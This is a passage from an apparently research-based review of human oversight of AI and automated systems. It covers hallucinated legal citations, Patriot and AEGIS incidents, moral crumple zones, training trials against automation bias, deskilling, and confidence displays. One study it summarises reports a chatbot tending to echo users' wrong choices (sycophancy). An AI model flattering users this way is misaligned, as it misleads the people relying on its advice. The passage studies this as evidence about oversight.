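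Sidney Dekker developed the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He stressed that each step usually looks sensible to the people who take it, given what they know and what their employer rewards. An investigator who calls the last step reckless may be showing hindsight bias. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control, and she bases her method for investigating accidents on the same view. Legislators, regulators, managers and operators each set limits on the level below and need accurate feedback from it. A manager who sees only how many cases a team closes per day will not learn that its reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

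The Illinois law firm's earlier policy required approval from the IT department and the firm's leadership before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the incident, the policy required only that the lawyer meticulously review the output. The published account gives no reason for the change, so commercial pressure is only a guess. The partner who used ChatGPT said she knew that other partners would review her work, and they did. But the lead lawyer told the court that he did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. None of the firm's several layers of experienced reviewers had looked up the invented case.

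Kahn and colleagues examined two air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, which allow a rough comparison of two organisations with similar technology. Both systems are highly automated and long predate today's AI. They can track aircraft and missiles and, in some modes, fire without a human command. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgment. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which were fatal, with three deaths in total. In some of these incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a target that the system had misidentified.

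The Navy trained its crews to distrust the equipment and assigned several sailors to identify each contact. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were already fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. Organisations apparently influence whether people accept wrong outputs, as the Army's practices encouraged, or fail to use correct ones, as happened on the Vincennes. It is unclear how strong that influence is, because the evidence is a handful of incidents in two services with different missions, and the Vincennes crew were under extreme stress.

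Those who favour this explanation would first change targets, staffing and the information that reaches managers. One weakness of the theory is its breadth. Every incident has a budget and a manager behind it, so an investigator can always find an organisational cause. To be testable, the theory has to predict that the same people with the same tool will catch fewer errors under one set of targets than under another. It also has to explain why some people check their work when colleagues in the same conditions do not.

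### The oversight role is often unworkable

Some critics doubt that better training, screens or staffing can make human oversight work. They think organisations often put a human in the loop to make a system acceptable, and that this person cannot do the job she is supposedly there to do.

Elish calls what happens to that person afterwards a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish thinks this can happen without anyone planning it, because of how companies divide up the work and how journalists report an accident.

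Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which did not involve AI. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save time and money. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at length, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

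Rules can set up this outcome before anything goes wrong. Elish points out that under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. Federal rules also still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software and its designers may control it for most of the flight.

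Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is. She names an exception, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose overdoses the press attributed to a computer fault. Kahn and colleagues observe that the software often gets the blame after incidents with autonomous vehicles, though in the 2018 Uber crash that opens Elish's article, the local police chief pointed towards the backup driver within days. A moral crumple zone is also a claim about blame, and it explains the failure only if the operator lacked the information, time or authority to prevent it. An investigator has to establish that separately.

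In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines that question for courts, police forces and welfare agencies. He surveyed 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as European data protection law does. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm at their discretion. The rest require human involvement to be "meaningful", as Washington State's facial recognition rules do.

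Green finds two flaws in all of these policies. First, he argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and to blame a junior official when it fails. One of his cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. If judges cannot tell when a score is wrong, their freedom to ignore it protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

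Green's conclusion is stronger for some tasks than for others, because human review is much more likely to work when the reviewer has an independent way to find the answer. The lawyers could have checked every citation in a public database, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, and may never learn whether the score was right. For many of the government algorithms in Green's survey, reviewers also have no independent way to find the answer.

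### Restrict the AI or remove the human

Critics who agree that a person cannot supervise a system draw opposite conclusions. Some would take the AI out of the decision. The US consumer group Public Citizen argues that institutions often press professionals to approve AI recommendations quickly, especially where volumes are high, so a doctor's supervision may exist in name only. It wants regulators to suspend AI systems that perform core medical functions until they determine whether those systems can operate lawfully and safely.

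Another complaint in the campaign closely resembles Elish's. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The letter also asks the boards to insist on "clear physician accountability" for AI that practises medicine. These demands conflict. If the physician has no time to review a recommendation, making her more clearly accountable for it makes her more of a crumple zone, shielding the company from blame.

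The opposite conclusion is to let the system act alone where it does better that way. A simple calculation shows when a reviewer makes results worse. Suppose that a system is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and, by mistake, changes a share *f* of its right outputs into wrong ones. She improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

A reviewer who corrects 40% of a system's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the system already is. Over 1,000 cases, if the system is 90% accurate, she fixes 40 errors and adds 27, so accuracy rises to 91.3%. If it is 95% accurate, she fixes 20 and adds 28.5 on average, so accuracy falls to about 94.2%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the more accurate system leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. Bainbridge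 cites an early study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help for a different reason. They made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a hospital might accept 28 needless changes to safe prescriptions to stop 20 dangerous ones. The calculation also assumes that someone has measured *a* under the conditions in which the system will work, and rare disasters may not show up in any test of reasonable size. The case for removing human review is therefore strongest in tasks where errors are frequent, measurable and reversible. Removing the reviewer also leaves open who is responsible for the remaining errors.

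Nobody can take over when a failure develops within seconds, so Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment needed. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Medicine now faces a slower version of this choice. In May 2026, FSMB (2026) set up a group to advise state boards on AI in medical practice, particularly tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

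Green would allow agencies to use algorithms, but not without supervision. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system. This moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the agency buying the system. It would also delay tools that turn out to be useful, and a public body may be no better than a tired official at judging technical evidence.

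### Questions that separate the explanations

The most direct test of the competence view is whether training works. If ignorance is the main problem, people who learn how a system fails should catch more of its errors without rejecting more of its correct outputs. Bainbridge's argument implies that a lecture will do little, realistic practice will do more, and the benefit will fade unless the practice continues. Green would expect much of the problem to remain after training. To distinguish these predictions, researchers would have to test participants with unannounced errors some months after the course, not only on the day.

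If Norman is right, and Sarter and Woods are too, better displays should help, provided that the system has accurate information to show. But Rasmussen's model suggests that if a clearer screen lets reviewers work faster, managers may raise the quota, turning the gain in safety into a gain in output. A laboratory study with a fixed number of cases would miss this effect. Researchers would need to follow a workplace long enough to see how managers used the time saved.

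The explanations also differ on whom people defer to. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may trust the machine, or may not want to contradict the manager who introduced it. She may also have no other information, in which case it is reasonable to agree with a system that is usually right. The approval would be recorded the same way in each case. Showing people the same wrong advice under the name of a computer, a colleague or a superior would help to distinguish these reasons.

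Nearly everyone accepts that speed matters, but they disagree about how. On the organisational view, haste results from quotas and staffing. In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green says that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Charlotin's database also suggests that time pressure contributes to false citations, according to The Straits Times. Yet the lawyer in the New York trademark case found time for three rounds of AI review. If people don't spend extra time on checking, slower work will cost money and catch few additional errors.

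AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, raise Bainbridge's problem of checking a computer that works faster than its supervisor can follow. Making an agent pause and explain every step removes much of its value, but without those pauses it may finish before its supervisor has understood the first steps. Under a competence rule, the supervisor would still be responsible, while a designer would look for the few steps where a pause is worth the delay. If supervisors with good tools, enough time and real authority still miss most of an agent's serious errors, critics of human oversight will have their strongest evidence yet.

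## Would better training prevent these failures?

An organisation that promises "more training" after an AI incident could mean at least four different things. Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. A doctor there may not know how to operate it, and so not realise that it only checks images she uploads. She may know how to operate it but not know when it fails, for example on X-rays of small children. She may misunderstand her own role because she assumes that a radiologist will look at every image after her. Or she may have lost the skill of finding hairline fractures herself after years of relying on the software. A course that fills one of these gaps may not fill the others.

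### Operating the system

People can gain little from using an accurate system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. They did not test these explanations, and training in prompting would address only the first.

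*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested such a course on 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in an emergency, first alone and then with GPT-4o. The more wrong items a person had chosen, the more wrong items the AI tended to recommend. Everyone then watched a video about AI, including its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned five general prompting tips, while the other learned five ways to counter this tendency, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism.

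After the specialised course, the AI was much less likely to repeat participants' wrong items at the same rank. But it still included about as many of their wrong items as before, and neither group's final rankings improved significantly. The study was small enough to miss a modest gain, and it had no untrained group for comparison.

### Knowing when the system fails

The most direct evidence on AI literacy comes from a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained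 deliberate errors.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The second group received flawed advice on only three of the six cases, so the effect on those three was probably larger than these averages suggest.

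Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in the trial from the language model's mistakes. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. There is also reason to expect any general course to help only partly, because a physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to judge whether each of the six recommendations is wrong.

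Two older experiments, neither with modern AI, suggest that the type of training matters. In one, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation did not flag). Adding a second crew member reduced neither type, as one would expect if both people relied on the same instruments.

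In one study, experiencing an automatic system's failures during training reduced some errors but not others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses later made fewer omission errors, in which people overlook a fault because no alarm sounds, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as everyone else. They had apparently learned that the system could miss a fault, but did not apply that lesson to its diagnoses.

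Training reduced one type of error in each of the two experiments, but they had too few participants and their tasks differed too much to establish a general rule. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They may not prevent it entirely, but the two experiments provide some evidence that training can reduce errors.

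People will not get enough experience of AI errors from ordinary use if those errors are rare. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that students who check a good model's answers usually find nothing wrong and so trust it a little more each time. The errors that remain are fluent and plausible, which also makes them harder to spot. Rowe presents no data, but this is the familiar mechanism behind complacency. A teacher could counter it by planting errors, controlling how often they occur and telling students afterwards what they missed.

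Several recent trials include deliberately wrong AI outputs, but to test people rather than train them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading AI explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) is closer to a training study. It describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then did an exercise with a chatbot.

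How an AI behaves during practice can also affect what people learn. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw only its yes-or-no verdicts, some saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and some saw probabilities that were too cautious. They then judged 120 new images without the AI. Calibration improved only in the group that had seen the overly cautious probabilities, where the error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

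All three groups became about three points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display mainly made people less sure of themselves. That might help them overrule an AI only when they have good reason to, but it could equally lead them to defer to it more. The experiment did not test which.

### Knowing one's own role

People can understand a system and still not check it because they think somebody else will. Telling them they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots the researchers made accountable for their performance did not do significantly better, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they analysed the data afterwards, and pilots who feel accountable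 may simply be more careful people. The study therefore doesn't show that a course can instil the feeling.

An English case shows that the problem can extend to people who never use the AI. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised to members of Parliament for giving them incorrect evidence about a decision to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had produced false intelligence about a match that never took place. Laker writes in *When leaders don't understand AI, public trust is the real casualty* that a senior leader had also denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. An independent report found a "failure of leadership".

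Whoever used Copilot needed to know that it can invent a football match, and to check the fixture, which would have taken minutes. The leaders who relied on the result needed to know that it came from Copilot. A course on the limits of AI does little for a chief constable who believes he is reading an officer's research, so the force also needed a rule that staff label AI output and record who verified it. Laker, a professor of leadership, blames missing rules, training and verification in general terms, but gives no evidence about what training the Copilot user had received, so it is unclear whether a training gap contributed.

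Lawyers who use chatbots themselves have less excuse for not knowing their role. Yet the Illinois partner who cited an invented case and the Louisiana lawyer who filed fabricated quotes had each received a warning about their own work. They lacked the habit of opening every cited case before filing. People may not form that habit even after hearing many times that it is necessary.

These cases show that warnings sometimes fail, not that they are useless. If warning 1,000 lawyers reduced the number who filed another false citation from 100 to 20, the 20 would appear in Charlotin's database and perhaps in the newspapers, while nobody would hear about the 80 who were deterred. Finding out how often warnings work would require a comparison with lawyers who received none.

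### Losing the skill to check

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than in clinical use, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital. Still, the very experienced radiologists did much better when the advice was wrong, so it is important to know whether using AI erodes expertise.

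A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 suggests that better training might prevent these failures. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared only procedures that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, although all 19 doctors were experienced.

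The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the software caused it. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the later period. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the procedures and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

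*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome this time was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

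| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. After its removal, they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. Results also varied between doctors, and six of the 13 found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their individual results are unreliable.

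Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have fallen into a habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, and they may lose that habit once they stop using it. That would be less serious than a permanent loss of skill, but hospitals that adopt such software rarely plan to remove it. For them, the relevant remedy would be the one Bainbridge proposed, regular unaided practice for as long as the software is in use.

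### Patriot and AEGIS

Military crews train far longer than 20 hours, and the US Army and Navy have taught their crews different attitudes toward two similar systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Neither is AI in the modern sense. With either system, the crew can identify a radar contact by hand, let the system identify it and then decide for themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

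Kahn and colleagues trace the Army's preference for automatic engagement partly to the threat of ballistic missiles, which official guidance from 2002 said left crews very little time to decide whether to fire. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Because of this reputation, the guidance and a training programme that critics called rote, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

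In two of the three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in Iraq in 2003, the system misidentified coalition aircraft. Only these two are evidence about how crews treated the system, because in the third the Patriot battery was the target, after someone mistook it for an enemy missile site. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays, software and operating protocols as badly suited to the mission. Better-trained crews would still have had to notice a wrong identification on a poor display.

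Navy sailors can identify contacts by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. If a contact did not respond, they should get as many aircraft as possible to investigate it. If there was no time, they had to assume it was an enemy. Distrust of the equipment can therefore make a crew more likely to fire. The manual also told sailors to train until their actions were "almost second nature", which sounds similar to the drills that critics blamed the Army for.

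This manual appeared three years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, and the Navy may have written parts of it in response, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

Even with better documents, the comparison would not be a controlled test of training. The services also differed in their missions, staffing and standing orders, and nobody assigned crews to an approach at random. Kahn and colleagues chose the systems because the two services run very similar technology in very different ways, but do not count how often each service's crews rightly accepted or overruled the system. A Patriot crew with a few seconds to stop a missile might have done worse with the Navy's procedures.

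The Patriot case study suggests that training does little when orders conflict with it. A course on automation bias would probably have had little effect on crews whose guidance was to leave the system in automatic mode. An office has the same problem if it teaches staff to question an AI's outputs but measures them by how fast they approve those outputs.

### Is training the cheapest and weakest remedy?

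Training can appeal to managers whether or not it works, because they can arrange it quickly without changing the product, staffing or targets, and it shows the public that they have acted. Safety specialists commonly rank it below changes to equipment. A better screen helps everyone who uses it, including new staff and people at the end of a night shift, while a course has to reach each person, who then has to remember it at the right moment. Organisations don't always reach everyone, as the missing attendance logs at Kenwood High School suggest. A legal duty to make staff AI-literate could have the same weakness if employers can meet it with a lecture.

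The results from Pakistan and the repeat offenders in court give the objection some support. But they mostly concern people who had heard about AI errors, and Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing a failure changed behaviour in a way that hearing about one did not. Better screens are also limited, because no display can flag an error that the system gives no sign of. The only protection then is a person who can judge the case independently.

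Training and redesign can also work together. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians who had taken AI training received six recommendations, three of them flawed. Those who also saw cues about the accuracy of the advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. This shows that cues can improve on training alone, but the trial did not test whether they would work as well without training.

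The objection is also only partly right about cost. A lecture is cheap, but a hospital that sends 500 doctors on a 20-hour course loses 10,000 hours of their time, or about six years of one doctor's full-time work. Regular practice with realistic errors would cost more, and the hospital might have to revise the exercises whenever the supplier updated the model. A manager should therefore want evidence that the training works before choosing it over a better screen or an extra member of staff.

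A more serious danger is that training makes people distrust AI advice in general without making them better at telling when it is wrong. In a test reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts answered questions about art before and after seeing an AI's advice. On questions where the advice was misleading, their accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Participants who did best on these questions tended to do worse on the ones where the AI was right (correlation −0.42). Some of them may have been rejecting advice in general.

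A small increase in suspicion can cancel out a large improvement in catching errors. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 1,000 cases, and a course raises the share of its errors that reviewers correct from 40% to 55%. Reviewers then correct 7.5 more errors on average. If the course also raises the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change from 3% to 4%, they spoil 9.5 more. The organisation's results get worse, even though the reviewers would score higher on a test that contained only errors.

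### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign people who do the same job with the same AI tool to one of three groups. The first would get no training, the second a lecture on the tool's errors, and the third the same lecture followed by practice on cases with planted errors. Several months later, researchers would plant errors in the participants' normal work without announcing when, and have someone intercept any that participants missed.

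The planted errors should include both wrong outputs and missing warnings, because training has reduced one without the other. Some should be of a type that participants never practised, to show whether they had learned to check or had only memorised examples. Researchers would have to measure how many errors participants caught, how many correct outputs they rejected and how long they took.

Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose that untrained people catch 40% of planted errors, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. If every catch were independent, they would need about 170 planted errors in each group. But some people are better at catching errors than others, so ten results from one person tell researchers less than one result from each of ten people. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number of planted errors has to grow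 by this factor:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 476 errors per group, or 48 people with ten errors each. The trial would need 144 people, a little over three times as many as the trial in Pakistan.

Making the trial realistic would be harder than making it large enough. If the tool is normally wrong in 2% of cases, each person has to work through about 500 cases to encounter ten errors. Researchers could put the ten errors into 40 cases, but participants would soon notice that the tool was unreliable and become more careful than they are at work. The trial would therefore have to run for weeks in a workplace whose managers were willing to let researchers alter its AI.

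If only the practice group caught more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, organisations would have good reason to replace their courses with exercises. If both groups improved equally, the lecture would be better value. If neither did better than people with no training, the money should go to clearer screens or more time per case.

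## Do displays of confidence and limits help people catch errors?

Displaying an AI system's confidence and limits is one alternative to training, but experiments only partly support the idea that this helps people catch errors. Such displays often change how much people trust an answer without making them better at telling whether it is right. Displays that give people something they can check for themselves produce better results.

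### How an interface misleads

Imagine a pharmacist who reviews doses suggested by an AI system. If the screen shows every dose in the same plain type, she cannot tell a guess from a well-supported answer. A label of "85%" helps only if she knows what the number measures. The system may have calculated the dose from an outdated body weight, and she will not notice unless the screen shows the weight and its date. Accepting a dose may take one click while changing it requires a typed reason, which makes an error easier to accept than to correct. If the screen warns her about every third prescription and nearly all the warnings concern harmless issues, she will probably stop reading them. If the product has "expert" in its name, she may expect more from it than its engineers do. An interface can also make information it contains hard to find, as happened with the cancellation message on the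 principal's phone at Kenwood.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models' assertive phrasing, neat structure and citations can lead readers to mistake polish for reliability. This is plausible, but none of the clinical studies Sánchez reviewed tested it directly.

There is better evidence on what happens when correcting an output takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people each checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Participants compared the figures with the original tables. Half only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while the other half also had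 to type the right value whenever they rejected one.

Participants who had to type the right value for any figure they rejected let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work apparently discouraged both careless and justified rejections. This trade-off may be acceptable for emissions data, but a hospital might not accept it for drug doses. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person spot errors and another fix them.

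### What a confidence score means

Researchers often measure poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, as expected calibration error. They group outputs by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an AI answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The error is:

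0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

To catch errors, a reviewer needs confidence scores that are lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. A perfectly calibrated system, with a calibration error of 0, can still fail to provide them. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

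Rare events cause a different misunderstanding. Take 100,000 camera scenes, 10 of which contain a gun, and a detector that finds 9 of the 10 guns and falsely flags 1% of the other scenes:

| | Gun | No gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| No alert | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 90% of guns, but only 9 of its 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real. For nine in ten alerts to be real, it could falsely flag only one of the 99,990 harmless scenes.

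The same detector would look excellent in a test where half the images contained guns. Out of 1,000 images, it would correctly flag 450 and falsely flag 5, so 99% of its alerts would be real. A manufacturer could calibrate the detector's scores on those images, report the results accurately, and still sell a system whose scores were far too high for a school.

The students at Kenwood allege that the alert carried a 90% rating, in a county where fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. An alert with a high score may well be more reliable than the average alert, but we would need a record of how many 90% alerts were real to know by how much. The score also may not be a probability. Many detectors produce a number between 0 and 1 that ranks images by how strongly they match what the detectors were trained to detect. People can't read that number as a probability until someone has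 compared it with outcomes.

Confidence scores from language models have similar problems. One method uses the probability the model gave each word, which measures how predictable the wording was, so a popular misconception can score highly. Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number. A number is therefore not necessarily more precise than a phrase, though other models may behave differently.

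### How people use confidence scores

People disagree about what a confidence score means even when it is accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

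The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Some also saw a signal of high or low confidence in the form of a label, a percentage or a sentence, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. A high-confidence signal raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, whether or not the answer was right, so such a signal helps only to the extent that it is accurate. However, participants rated a stranger's conversation and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured their impressions rather than how often they missed errors.

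In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no display of uncertainty, while the others saw uncertainty shown for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group without a display.

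The displays did change behaviour. Participants who saw no uncertainty agreed with the AI 67% of the time and opened links on 56% of questions. Those who saw uncertain words shaded red agreed 73% of the time, and those who saw a diagram with a score for each step opened links on 32% of questions. The researchers suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The study used ordinary scores, which are often overconfident, so better scores might have given better results. The displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the numbers.

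People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they quickly find out when it was wrong. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence scores meant. The researchers describe a person's reading of a score with this equation:

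log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence score, *v* is the person's own estimate that the AI is right, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is the weight the person gives to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. At the start, participants' *b* averaged about 0.60 and their *w* about 0.69. With those values, a person reads a score of 50% as about 65% and a score of 10% as about 29%, so a low score is a weaker warning than a designer might expect.

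Participants' accuracy with an overconfident AI rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the confidence scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use them. Everyone received feedback after each of the 50 rounds, and the AI was wrong half the time. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, and will see far fewer AI errors.

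High confidence can also make people reject advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with help from a supposed AI lie detector. The more confident the AI's verdict was, the further people departed from it, especially when the verdict was that a statement was a lie. Their changes worsened the AI's results or did not improve them. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and dislike accusing others. Part of the effect may come from the answer scale, since an extreme score leaves more room to move away from it.

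According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in themselves also moves towards the confidence that an AI displays. This helps an overconfident person if the AI is less confident than she is, but makes her more overconfident if the AI is more confident.

### Explanations and checking

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that whether an explanation is more useful than a score depends on the task, even though a reader can look for mistakes in an explanation. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer. After the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

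Verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test gave a different result. The researchers chose ten questions of which the AI had answered six correctly, and divided 80 people into four groups:

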